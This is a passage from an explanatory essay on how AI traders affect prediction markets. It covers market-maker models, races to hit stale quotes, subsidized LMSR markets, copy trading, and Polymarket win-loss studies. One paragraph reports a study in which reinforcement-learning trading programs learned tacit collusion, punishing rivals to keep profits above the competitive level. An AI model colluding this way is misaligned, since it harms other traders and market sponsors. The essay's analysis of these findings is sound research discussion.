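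A market that closes in this way tends to stay closed. Glosten and Milgrom point out that the market maker learns nothing without trades, so she has no reason to narrow the gap between her buying and selling prices until the informed traders leave or the information comes out some other way. They suggest everyone could be better off if she had to accept losses on some trades and could recover them on others.

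A sponsor can cover those losses instead. Suppose 25% of potential traders are informed, so that market makers would stop quoting prices without a subsidy. A reward of two cents per completed trade is just enough to bring back offers to buy at 40 cents and sell at 60. As long as noise traders stay, each extra cent per trade narrows the gap between the two prices by two cents.

These figures come from the model, and no exchange has tested them. Kalshi and Polymarket also structure their rewards differently, paying for standing offers whether or not anyone accepts them. A maker could withdraw her offers for the minute around a scheduled announcement and lose almost none of the day's reward. The sponsor would then have paid for narrow gaps when makers faced the least danger.

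### Several AIs that know the same thing

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, each trader can buy only one contract. An AI trading agent also decides how much to buy, and it has to consider that a large order will move the price against it. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this choice for a single informed trader. The informed trader and the noise traders submit orders at the same time. Competing market makers see only the total and set the price equal to the contract's expected value given that total.

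Kyle's informed trader limits her order because each extra contract raises the price she pays for all of them. In equilibrium, the price reveals exactly half of what she knows, however much noise trading there is. Kyle showed that this is the only equilibrium in which orders and prices follow linear rules. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) proved that it is the only equilibrium of any kind, so the model makes only one prediction about how far an order moves the price.

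Kyle's proof extends to N traders who all know the same thing. Let λ be the amount by which one extra contract moves the price. A trader who knows how much the others will buy does best by buying 1/(λ(N+1)) contracts for each dollar of mispricing. Together, the N traders push the price N/(N+1) of the way to the right value, on average. The makers then choose the λ that makes the price correct given these orders:

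λ = √N/(N+1) × σ_v/σ_u

total informed profit = √N/(N+1) × σ_v × σ_u

share of their information in the price = N/(N+1)

Here σ_v is the makers' uncertainty about the fair price before trading and σ_u is the typical size of the noise traders' net order, both as standard deviations. The makers break even, so noise traders lose what informed traders win.

Suppose σ_v is 10 cents and σ_u is 1,000 contracts. (Kyle assumes that values follow a bell curve, which is a reasonable approximation for a probability that probably lies somewhere between 30% and 70%.)

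| Informed traders | Price move from a 1,000-contract order | Noise traders' total loss | Profit per informed trader | Information in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 cents | $50.00 | $50.00 | 50% |
| 4 | 4.0 cents | $40.00 | $10.00 | 80% |
| 10 | 2.9 cents | $28.75 | $2.87 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.0 cent | $9.90 | $0.10 | 99% |

Competition among AI traders with the same information reduces noise traders' losses. A single informed trader limits how much it trades to protect its profit. When there are ten, the others will take any profit that one leaves, so together they trade more and the price ends up closer to the truth. Noise traders then buy and sell at better prices.

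In Glosten and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the gap widens as the informed share rises, because fewer noise traders are left to spread the cost over. Kyle's model keeps the amount of noise trading fixed. In both models, the first informed trader makes noise traders worse off. In the table, her arrival raises their loss from nothing to $50, and they still lose $9.90 when there are a hundred informed traders. Smith draws the same conclusion from a related model by Admati and Pfleiderer, in which people who trade for reasons other than information benefit as the number of informed traders grows but would do best with none.

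Competition among informed traders reveals their information even faster when trading continues over many rounds. In the multi-round version of Kyle's model, a lone informed trader reveals her information gradually. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that several traders with the same information reveal most of it very quickly, and all of it immediately if the rounds are close enough together.

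LLM forecasters that read the same public documents probably come close to this case. A trader like the freight broker in the earlier example does not, because nobody else has heard from her clients. On that part of the evidence, she is still the only informed trader, as in Kyle's model.

Programs might also learn not to compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated informed trading programs that learned by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with profit as the reward. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated, generalized version of Kyle's game. One way to sustain such profits is for each program to trade gently until a suspicious price move suggests that another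 has stopped doing so, then trade aggressively as punishment. The simulations used Q-learning, a much simpler method than a language model, and the programs traded against each other repeatedly. Agents have less opportunity to learn restraint on a one-off question with new entrants, but they might learn it on a site where the same few agents trade hundreds of similar questions.

### If the noise traders leave

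By the same formulas, trading costs rise if noise traders leave because they keep losing. In the market with ten informed traders, if the typical noise order falls from 1,000 contracts to 250, a 1,000-contract order moves the price by 11.5 cents instead of 2.9. The informed traders' total profit drops from $28.75 to $7.19, but the price still contains 91% of their information.

The accuracy stays the same because informed traders reduce their orders in proportion to the noise. The market makers see a smaller total order with the same ratio of information to noise. A sponsor who only reads the price would notice no difference, but trading would be much more expensive.

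This result requires information to be free, since an AI won't spend two dollars researching a question to earn 72 cents. It also requires traders who don't mind risk. Kyle notes that the effect of noise on prices would no longer cancel out if the informed trader were risk averse, and an agent with a small budget has similar reasons for caution.

Neither of Kyle's results carries over directly to a market that a sponsor subsidizes through an LMSR. The sponsor sets how far an order moves the price when it chooses b, so noise traders face the same price impact whether one AI is trading or a hundred. Competition still makes the price move sooner, but the first AI to correct the price can take the whole reward for doing so. The AIs can collect the subsidy even if nobody else trades.

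### Racing to hit an old offer

A maker can also lose to traders who know no more than she does, if they react faster. Suppose she is selling at 42 cents when a court decision makes the contract worth 95. Her offer is now a stale quote, and everyone sees the news, including her. She sends a message to cancel the offer while other traders send messages to accept it, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first.

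In 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim blamed these races on the design of modern exchanges, which treat time as continuous and handle requests one at a time. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, the exchange has to process one firm's request first. If six equally fast firms take part and one of them made the offer, that firm has a one-in-six chance of cancelling it in time. Makers pass the expected loss on to all traders by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and firms spend money to become a few millionths of a second faster. The economists proposed batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and process them together, to remove the advantage of being slightly faster.

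Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so for years nobody could measure how much these races cost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts to trade and to cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

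The average stock in the FTSE 100, which tracks Britain's hundred largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth were unprofitable one second later. But races made up about 22% of trading volume, and 44% under the broadest definition that Aquilina and colleagues tried. They estimated that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and that a market design without them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

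Prices jump much further in a forecasting market. The average race in London was worth about half of the smallest possible price step, whereas a ruling or an election call can move a contract by fifty cents at once. We can't infer from share trading in 2015 how often such races happen on Kalshi or Polymarket, but the danger to a slow maker doesn't depend on the exact number. In an appendix, Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms can still break even by posting offers in the 2015 model, but in every race a faster firm hits the slow firm's offer.

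A person who leaves an offer standing overnight is about as slow to react as a maker can be. Suppose she offers to sell 200 contracts at 42 cents when the fair price is 40. If there is no news, a noise trader may accept, and she makes $4. If a court ruling at 3 a.m. raises the contract's value to 95 cents, a program buys all 200 and she loses $106. If the ruling instead lowers the value to 5 cents, nobody wants to buy at 42, so she gains nothing. She needs about 27 nights of $4 profits to recover the $106 loss.

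A cheap program that checks the news every ten minutes is fast enough to exploit offers that a person left open while asleep, and its owner needs to worry only about competing programs. Bots that react to share prices or sports scores have existed for years. A language model can also read a court ruling or a ministry's press release and work out which side it favors, so it can exploit old offers on the kind of policy question that a sponsor might pay for.

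### Where informed traders go when they have a choice

A market maker who can't withdraw her offers in time can instead quote prices outside the range that news could move the price to, as order-book makers do in Zang and colleagues' model.

In the model, makers and the LMSR's funders commit their money while the price is 50 cents and can't change that decision later. Then news moves the fair price up or down by a known amount, say to 60 or 40 cents. Informed traders all see the news and trade on it immediately. Uninformed traders arrive next. They start from the new price but are willing to overpay for one side or the other. Finally, the contract pays out.

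A maker who offers to sell at 55 loses whenever the news is good. She is safe only if she sells at 60 or above and buys at 40 or below. Suppose she chooses 62 and 38. The informed traders then have no reason to use the order book. They go to the LMSR, which still offers contracts at 50, and buy until its price reaches 60. With b at 100 and no fee, the LMSR's fund loses about $2 on average. The order-book makers lose nothing to the informed traders and earn money from uninformed traders who pay 62 for a contract worth 60, or buy "no" at 62 when it is worth only 40.

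For a sponsor, this suggests that an LMSR running beside a busy exchange could attract most of the well-informed traders and few of the uninformed traders it profits from. Zang and colleagues model an LMSR owned by profit-seeking investors rather than a sponsor. The investors charge a fee and choose a fund size at which income from uninformed traders exceeds the losses to informed ones. A sponsor who wanted a price that was harder to move would choose a larger fund and might have to pay for losses that this income didn't cover. Under some assumptions about how traders choose between the two markets, a large enough fund would also take so much business from the order book that its market makers would leave.

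How the LMSR recovers its money should also concern a sponsor. As in the earlier example with a noise trader, the fund gains when uninformed traders push the price away from its correct value, and loses that gain if somebody corrects the price. In the model, informed traders act only once, before the uninformed traders arrive, so the fund keeps the money and the price stays wrong.

The model's other important assumption is that makers can't cancel or revise their offers. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that being able to do so is a large part of why order books are popular. A fast program on Kalshi can keep a narrow gap between its buying and selling prices all day and withdraw its offers when news breaks, so it doesn't need a gap wide enough to protect it from every possible announcement. The assumption is much closer to the truth for a person who leaves offers open while asleep.

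Their evidence comes partly from 275 Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over five minutes. In about a day of trading, regular makers earned 91.4% of their profit by holding contracts until they paid out, and the rest by buying and selling before then. Zang and colleagues infer that these makers were quoting where news couldn't cause them losses and profiting from people who overpaid. They reject the idea that the makers were informed, citing another study's finding that insider trading was unlikely to explain the biggest winners' returns on Polymarket. But that finding doesn't rule out skill, because a maker with a slightly better model of Bitcoin's next five minutes would also buy the underpriced side and hold it to the end. None of the data include an LMSR.

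Zang and colleagues found clearer evidence that order-book gaps add up across outcomes. For 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes, they calculated the cost of buying "yes" on every outcome, a bundle that always pays exactly one dollar. The bundle cost more when there were more outcomes, about ten cents more for ten than for two. Nearly all of the increase came from makers' markups, but the increase disappeared when they counted only prices from trades of at least 100 contracts. An LMSR without fees prices the same bundle at exactly one dollar, because one formula sets all the prices.

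### Taking offers and making them

In most of these models, informed traders accept offers, and the makers who post them bear the risk. If people post the offers and machines accept them, people lose money to adverse selection and to faster traders, so they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or stop posting offers. Machines can also post offers, though, and the same theory then implies a different result.

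Glosten and Milgrom show that the gap caused by adverse selection disappears if the maker knows everything the informed traders know. Competing makers then buy and sell at the same price, their best estimate of the contract's value. Suppose AI makers correctly value a contract at 80 cents and, to cover their costs, buy at 79 and sell at 81. A person who mistakenly thinks it is worth 60 sells to them at 79 and loses one cent on average, even though her estimate was off by 20 cents. She loses so little because the price is accurate and several makers compete for her order. A single AI maker with no rivals could pay her much less.

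Narrow gaps may also help slow traders less than they appear to. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) gives the example of a contract on an inflation report. Automated makers keep the gap small before the report, but when it is released, some traders react almost instantly and others arrive late. In Dalen's simulation of 320 markets, slower traders gained least from narrower gaps when news arrived. Dalen built these relationships into the simulation to test a method of measurement, so the result shows what researchers should look for but isn't evidence that it happens on a real exchange.

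The same firm can both post offers and take other people's. In the London data, the six firms most active in races did about 80% of the taking but also supplied about 42% of the offers that racers hit. A program on a forecasting market could likewise post offers with a narrow spread on quiet days and take other people's outdated offers when news breaks. The number of AI accounts in a market is therefore weak evidence of whether they make trading cheaper or more expensive for everyone else.

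Suppose AI market makers value the export-rules contract at 80 cents and sell it at 82, while news from the freight broker's clients makes it worth 90. She can buy when she chooses and expect to make eight cents per contract, until the makers notice and raise their price. If she instead posts an offer to buy at 79 and stops watching the market, she may get a few contracts at that lower price from noise traders. But if the ministry drops the plan while she is away, a trading program may sell her all the contracts she offered to buy, at more than they are now worth.

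## What machines learn from other people's trades

When the freight broker buys from AI market makers, they raise their price once they detect what she is doing. Another program could detect it too and buy alongside her. It could do this without any information about export rules, as long as it had evidence that she has some. This is information extraction, which means inferring what other traders know from their orders and trading on it.

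Suppose the price is 80 cents, and the broker has spent two evenings calling clients, time she values at $100. The calls convince her that the right price is 90 cents. Few contracts are on offer at any moment, so she plans to buy 500 an hour for four hours. If nobody is watching, makers raise the price by a cent after each purchase, and she pays 82, 83, 84 and 85 cents. She expects to make $130 on the contracts, or $30 after subtracting the $100 for her time.

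If a program is also watching the market, it detects that someone bought 500 contracts at 82 cents when there was no news. Polymarket publishes every account's trades, so there the program could also look up the buyer's record. It might find that the price rose ten cents after four of her last five purchases and didn't move after the other. Based on that record, the contract is worth 88 cents on average, so the program buys everything offered for less. The broker then has to pay 88 cents each for her other 1,500 contracts, and her expected profit falls to $70, which is $30 less than her research cost.

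Language models handle a simple, one-step inference like this reasonably well, as Galanis found, though they struggle with longer chains. The price reaches 88 cents within about an hour, whereas the broker alone would have taken four hours to move it to 85. A sponsor who looked only at this question would be pleased, but the damage comes on the next question if the broker decides that her calls aren't worth making.

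In an LMSR market she can protect herself from copiers by buying everything at once, because the automated market maker always has contracts for sale. With b at 100, a single trade that moves the price from 80% to 90% earns her the whole expected reward of $3.70 and leaves nothing for a copier. That trade costs $69.30, though. If she has only $28.80 to spend this week, she can move the price to 85% and expect to earn $2.60. A program that guesses her estimate is 90% can then move the price there and expect to earn the remaining $1.10.

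The copier pays more than the broker. The broker paid an average of 82.6 cents per contract, and an identical purchase immediately afterwards would cost 87.0 cents. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) calls this disadvantage the "imitation penalty" and derives it for meme coins, joke cryptocurrencies that also trade on a price formula. The program raises the sponsor's expected payment from $2.60 to $3.70, but the sponsor gets a better forecast than the broker's money alone could have produced.

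### Why a price can't contain everything

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a contradiction in the idea of a perfectly informative price. If the price already revealed everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research. If research costs money, people would then stop doing it, and the price would have no information to reveal. So the price has to leave out enough information to repay those who do the research. Traders take up research until the last one to do so only just covers her costs.

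In the earlier example from Kyle's model, one informed trader made $50, four made $10 each and ten made $2.87 each. If research costs $10 per trader, four traders do it and the price contains 80% of what they know. If a better tool cuts the cost to $2.87, ten traders do it and the price contains 91%. If research costs $60, nobody does it and the price contains none of the information it would have produced.

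By this argument, cheap AI analysis should improve prices, and it probably does for information that a machine can find. Improving prices is harder when a market needs both information that costs two dollars to get and information that takes someone two evenings on the phone to gather.

### When machine analysis replaces human research, and when it helps

Suppose an LMSR market with b at 100 opens at 50% and closes before the answer comes out. A machine's inexpensive analysis favors the right side 80% of the time. The broker's investigation favors it 90% of the time, covers everything the machine would have found, and costs her $25. Without the machine, she expects to earn $36.80 from trading, so she investigates. If the machine trades first, it earns $19.30 on average and leaves her $17.50, which is less than the investigation costs. She doesn't investigate, and the market closes with a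 forecast that favors the right side 80% of the time instead of 90%.

Her $17.50 is an average of two different results. Seven times out of eight, her calls confirm the machine's forecast and she earns $3.70. One time in eight, she finds the forecast was wrong, and correcting the price earns her about $115. People who compete with a good machine would therefore get most of their reward from catching its occasional mistakes, and would need the patience to check many forecasts that turn out to be fine.

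General economic theory alone doesn't settle whether cheap, abundant data makes prices more or less informative. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*, cite a 2018 model by Dugast and Foucault in which prices become less informative once raw, imprecise information is cheap enough that traders stop paying for accurate information. Galanis cites a 2025 paper by Dugast and Foucault for the opposite result, that abundant data makes prices more informative.

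A sponsor can bring the broker back by opening the market at the machine's forecast and setting b slightly above 143, so that her average reward covers the $25. The sponsor then spends about $25 on average by the time the market closes, less than the $36.80 it spent before machines began trading.

In this example the two kinds of information are substitutes, meaning each is worth less once the other is in the price. In other cases they can be complements, meaning each makes the other worth more. Suppose the export rules will tighten only if the ministry has finished its draft and a parliamentary committee supports it. The two conditions are independent, each has a 50% chance, and the market opens at 25%. The machine can work out the committee's position from public speeches. Only the broker can find out whether the draft is finished, again for $25.

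If she trades first, she expects to earn $21.60, which is less than the research costs. If the machine trades first, half the time it finds that the committee is opposed and the price drops to zero, so she skips the research. The other half of the time, the price rises to 50% and finding out about the draft is worth $69.30. She does the research only in this case, and makes $44.30 after costs.

Most real questions probably involve some of each. An AI that has read every public document makes the broker's own reading of them worthless, but it may also show that the answer depends on one fact that can only be established by phone.

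### Evidence from stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have had automated traders for more than twenty years, and researchers disagree less about what these traders do than headlines suggest. None of these markets was subsidized, and most of the programs were execution bots that didn't study companies. The evidence bears on how machines extract information from other people's trades, and only indirectly on LLM forecasters.

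The best-known favorable result comes from the New York Stock Exchange, where clerks typed in the best prices by hand until 2003. The exchange automated the job that year, starting with six large stocks in January and finishing in May, which gave algorithms much quicker feedback. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007) studied 1,082 stocks, comparing those that had already switched with those that hadn't. In large stocks, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, entirely because losses to adverse selection fell. They found no clear effect in small stocks. Market makers' revenue rose, although the researchers had expected competition to reduce it. They suspect that algorithms lost less because they could cancel stale quotes in time.

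Lower adverse selection could also mean that fewer informed traders were trading, which would make the price less informative. But a few months is a short time for investors to give up on research. According to the abstract of the published version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), quotes became more informative while trades revealed less information.

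In *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013) studied Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that identified 26 high-frequency firms trading 120 stocks. They used a statistical model to split price movements into lasting changes, which they treated as information, and temporary errors. When the fast firms accepted other people's offers, they tended to trade in the direction of the lasting changes and against the errors. The firms traded partly on public news and partly on the order book. If far more people are waiting to buy than to sell, the price usually rises, and the fast firms bought first.

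The high-frequency traders' advantage lasted less than three or four seconds. Brogaard and colleagues acknowledge that if the information would have become public anyway, the benefit to society may be small or even negative, since other investors bear the cost. In a subsidized market, paying for such information would drain the subsidy.

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller 2018) measures how much of a company's earnings news was in the share price before the company announced it. It divides the price change around the announcement by the total change from a month before the announcement through the announcement itself. If a share rises by $10 over that period and $6 of the rise comes at the announcement, the ratio is 0.6. A high ratio means that investors found out little in advance. Across 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares over one quarter), each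 standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading was associated with 9% to 13% less information in the price before the announcement.

Algorithms might prefer stocks that few people research, so Weller used past share prices to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. Shares trade in steps of one cent, which is a smaller fraction of an expensive share's price, and algorithms trade more when the steps are relatively small. But expensive shares may differ from cheap ones in other ways.

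US regulators ran an experiment that provides a cleaner test. From October 2016, they raised the minimum price step from one cent to five for about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller stocks and left about 1,400 unchanged. In *Tick Size Tolls*, Lee and Watts (2018) found that algorithmic trading fell by about 11% in the stocks with the larger step. Prices of those stocks before earnings announcements then reflected more of the coming news, as Weller's result would predict. Investors also looked up these companies' official filings more often in the days before the announcements, which is fairly direct evidence that they were doing more research.

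However, the experiment changed the price step, which affected more than algorithmic trading. Trading also became more expensive, and larger quantities were on offer at the best price. Those larger quantities may themselves have suited people with research to trade on. Other studies of the same experiment concluded that prices had become less efficient. Lee and Watts reply that those studies looked at how prices responded to news and missed the research done before the news came out.

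Gider and colleagues studied much longer horizons, comparing 13 stock exchanges where high-frequency trading began between 2003 and 2009 with five Asian exchanges where taxes, fees or rules kept it out. After high-frequency trading began, share prices became worse at predicting companies' cash flows, by at least half a standard deviation at horizons of two years or more. Mutual funds also moved closer to holding the whole market, as they would if they were doing less research on individual companies. The study supports the same conclusion as the US experiment, but it is weaker evidence because it covers only 18 exchanges and uses start dates that other researchers had estimated from trading patterns.

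The favorable and unfavorable findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a company's good results will add $10 to its share price. With few algorithms, research moves the price by $5 in the weeks before the announcement, and the other $5 follows within several minutes of it. With more algorithms, research moves the price by $4.50, and the other $5.50 follows within a second. Brogaard and colleagues would find that the market had become faster, while Weller would find that it had become less informative. Only the price movement before the announcement would help a customs agency plan.

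The two views are supported by different studies of what seems to be the same event. Canadian regulators raised the cost of sending electronic messages to exchanges, and high-frequency trading fell. Brogaard and colleagues cite a study that found higher trading costs for retail investors afterwards, while Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, cite one that found lower costs for institutions. Both findings could easily be right, because small investors with no information benefit from cheap automated market making, while a fund that spends days building a position benefits when fewer programs can detect its trades.

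### Hiding, delaying and bluffing

Yang and Zhu added "back-runners" to Kyle's model. These traders know nothing about the asset, but after the first of two rounds each gets a rough reading of how much the informed traders bought, and in the second round they trade alongside the informed traders. If the readings are accurate enough, informed traders do best by adding random amounts to their first orders, which sometimes makes them trade in the wrong direction. With ten back-runners, adding this randomness is still their best strategy even if the error in each reading is about as large as all the noise trading in the market. More accurate readings can reduce the back-runners' profits, because informed traders do more to hide their trades.

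The broker could also use simpler disguises, such as varying her purchases or opening a new account. Yang and Zhu cite evidence that large orders cost more to complete when traders split them into pieces of regular size at regular intervals, presumably because programs recognize the pattern. If only half of similar purchases by unknown accounts come before a ten-cent rise, the program will pay no more than 85 cents. The broker then expects to make $115 instead of $70, which is enough to cover her research. As a result, the sponsor gets a less accurate price for a while.

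In a market with a scoring-rule market maker, whether a trader should hide information depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) worked this out for the LMSR in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, assuming that each trader has a private piece of evidence, that everyone knows how such evidence relates to the answer, and that traders may act more than once.

In one case, the answer already exists and each trader has seen a separate sign of it. An example is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials, where each customer knows only whether her own product broke in the first month. Trading honestly and immediately is the only equilibrium, so nobody gains by waiting or misleading the others. The signs are substitutes, so traders prefer to go first. If two traders each have evidence that is right 80% of the time and the liquidity parameter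 b is 100, the first expects to earn $19.30 and the second $12.60.

In the other case, the traders' evidence is independent and together determines the answer, as individual votes determine an election. Honest trading is then no longer an equilibrium. In the export market with two conditions, for example, the first trader expects to earn $21.60 and the second $34.70, so both would rather wait. Chen and colleagues proved that if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades. They suggest shrinking the rewards over time to give traders a reason not to wait. The price then approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate.

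When traders hold complementary information, each has a reason to let the other trade first, a drawback the earlier example left out. The machine's analysis makes the broker's research more valuable only if the machine trades first, but an AI that plans ahead would wait for her to trade. A sponsor can avoid this standoff by running the machine's analysis before the market opens and publishing it.

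Bluffing means trading against your own information to mislead others. Suppose the broker believes 90%, the LMSR price is 80% and a program copies her trades. She sells until the price is 70%, at an expected loss of $8. The program then sells too, pushing the price to 60%. She buys until the price is 90%, for an expected gain of $22.60. Her expected profit is nearly $15, compared with $3.70 if she had bought from 80% to 90% without bluffing. On average, the program loses the difference, and the sponsor pays no more than if she hadn't bluffed.

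If nobody follows her, she buys back from 70% to 90% and still makes $3.70, because in an LMSR without fees, reaching a price indirectly costs no more than reaching it directly. She risks losing the $8 if another informed trader corrects the price before she buys back. Chen and colleagues' equilibrium results assume that traders interpret each other's orders correctly. A program that copies orders mechanically doesn't, so its owner can expect people to take advantage of it.

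### Copying winners on Polymarket

Copy trading, the crudest form of information extraction, means picking accounts that have made money and repeating their trades. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, a forthcoming conference paper, Jia and Sun (2027) tested it on Polymarket in October 2026. They found 1,101 accounts with a good record over the previous 90 and 180 days. An account that had made a profit one week had 2.63 times the odds of making one the next week, but the advantage weakened when they excluded accounts with no gain or loss the week before.

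One trading program bought about a dollar's worth of contracts within five minutes of a chosen account's trade, unless the price had risen by more than five cents. Its 20 real purchases cost $20.36 and lost $3.04. A larger simulation, which checked each order against the available offers, made 283 purchases for about $693 and gained $44.18. One bet on the cryptocurrency Ether earned $56.07, and without it the simulation would have lost $11.89.

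Being late explains little of the real loss. The program paid more than the original trader 13 times out of 20, but the average difference was only 0.6 cents per contract, or perhaps 20 or 30 cents across all the purchases. Fees probably took a similar amount. Most of the loss came from copying losing bets, and 20 bets over a few days are too few to tell whether the chosen accounts had any skill. The test also used tiny orders, and a copier who wanted thousands of contracts would move the price much more.

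Jia and Sun didn't measure whether the copied traders lose, but their data suggest that many are at risk, since the accounts they followed added to existing positions nearly five times as often as they opened new ones. A trader who builds a position gradually is in the same situation as the broker buying 500 contracts an hour. Once she has finished buying, however, copiers help her by pushing up the price of what she owns, and she can sell to them.

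Copiers also add weight to the bets of people who know a lot but have little money. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), describes accounts in Polymarket's military markets that bet heavily on long shots and won unusually often. ACDC calls these accounts Orcas. Around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, large traders and bots piled into positions that Orcas had taken first. Orcas made an average return of 132%, while the large traders lost 2% and the bots lost 1%. These are overall returns, so they don't show what anyone made by copying. But the Orcas' high returns suggest that followers didn't take most of their profit. ACDC worries that an enemy could read the same trades as a warning of an attack.

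## Who wins and loses on today's prediction markets

Most accounts on Polymarket have lost money, and about ten thousand have taken three quarters of the winnings. Researchers know this because a public blockchain records every trade each account makes. Kalshi publishes its trades without account names, but each record shows which side posted the offer and which accepted it. Both exchanges run on order books with very little sponsor money, so most of the winners' money comes from the losers.

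### How concentrated the winnings are

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades with a volume of $67 billion. Among users who made a profit, the top 1% took 76.5% of all profits. In Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers put the share of users in profit at about 40%, and said that the top 0.1% of traders made roughly half of all gains. (An earlier draft had the top 1% taking 84% and 70.8% of users losing, the figures in Edelstein (2026), in *Study*.)

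Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) report in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* that the same records cover 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculate that buyers paid $24.6 billion. The larger volume figure is presumably notional.

Profits would be concentrated even if nobody had skill, because some people bet much more than others. If a thousand people bet $10 each on separate coin tosses, and ten people bet $100,000 each, about half of each group wins, and the five big winners take 99% of the profits. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well one month were modestly more likely to do well the next, but they caution that this may reflect which accounts stay in the sample rather than skill.

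### Separating skill from luck

Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung tested directly for skill, using 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, they compared each account's trades with simulated trades in random directions. For an account that made $4,000 on 50 trades, for example, each simulation would keep the markets and amounts the same, choose "yes" or "no" at random for each trade, and add up the profit. If only three of a thousand simulations made at least $4,000, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the account's profit.

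About 3.1% of accounts passed the researchers' test for skill. The researchers classified another 0.1% as market makers, and together the two groups took more than 30% of profits. Large winnings were a poor sign of skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed the test, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. TradeBytes (2026) reports that 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money on a separate set of events.

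Any test of this kind classifies some lucky accounts as skilled. With an error rate of 2.5%, 1.72 million accounts trading at random would include 43,000 that appeared skilled, not far short of the roughly 53,000 the researchers found. More convincingly, 44% of the accounts classified as skilled passed again on events outside the original sample. If luck explained everything, only a few percent would have.

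*How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* (Gomez-Cram) finds that the skilled 3% of accounts do most of the price discovery, moving prices toward the right answer. Everyone else generates most of the volume without making prices more accurate. Similarly, on the subsidized site Almanis, about 7% of the traders in a typical market pushed the price back toward a consistent estimate. But the skilled Polymarket accounts also react to news the moment it arrives. A program that reads a headline one second before everyone else would pass the test for skill, but a sponsor would gain almost nothing from it.

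### Picking more winners and losing money

Joshua Della Vedova analyzed 222 million prediction market trades and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* explains that he divided each trader's return into a part for choosing the right side and a part for getting a good price. Automated traders made $133 million despite choosing the right side only 49.9% of the time, while retail customers chose it 51.3% of the time and lost money.

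His example compares a contract bought at 50 cents with one bought at 85. The first buyer makes 50 cents if she is right and loses 50 if she is wrong, so if she is right 55% of the time, she makes an average of 5 cents per contract. The second buyer makes only 15 cents when he is right and loses 85 when he is wrong, so he has to be right 85% of the time to break even. If he is right 80% of the time, he loses an average of 5 cents per contract, even though he is right far more often than the first buyer.

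The real differences between groups are much smaller but work the same way. If retail traders paid an average of 53 cents for contracts that won 51.3% of the time, they would lose 1.7 cents per contract. Bots paying 48 cents for contracts that won 49.9% of the time would make 1.9 cents.

Timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. On average, bots bought more than eight days before the contract resolved, and casual retail traders bought about three days before. By the time the casual traders bought, news had usually moved the price toward the answer, so the winner was easier to pick but cost more. The rest of the bots' advantage came from posting offers instead of accepting them and from handling orders better. Among human traders, skill at choosing sides and skill at getting good prices were almost unrelated, sharing less than 1% of their variation.

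Della Vedova's subtitle, *Execution, not Information*, probably goes too far. Buying early isn't profitable in itself. A 50-cent contract is underpriced only if the event has more than a 50% chance, and if prices were always right, people who bought eight days early and people who bought three days early would both break even on average, before fees. So either the bots bought contracts that were too cheap, or the late buyers paid too much. Recognizing that a contract is too cheap is a form of forecasting, even if the percentage of winners doesn't measure it. A trader who buys contracts at 20 cents that win 30% of the time is an excellent forecaster, even though she loses most of her bets.

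Della Vedova compares each group's accuracy with what prices implied and finds that no group did better. This is evidence against widespread forecasting skill among the bots, though the comparison depends on which price serves as the benchmark. He warns that one common choice, the volume-weighted average price, creates a false link between accuracy and losses. The finding is also compatible with Gomez-Cram's result, because a skilled 3% can easily go unnoticed in a large group's average.

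### Profits from prices that don't add up

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched 86 million Polymarket bids for arbitrage, or buying a combination of contracts guaranteed to pay more than it costs. Traders made about $39.6 million this way between April 2024 and April 2025.

| What was wrong with the prices | How traders profited | Approximate profit |
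|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one outcome cost less than $1 together | Bought both | $5.9 million |
| "Yes" and "no" on one outcome sold for more than $1 together | Created a pair for $1 and sold both | $4.7 million |
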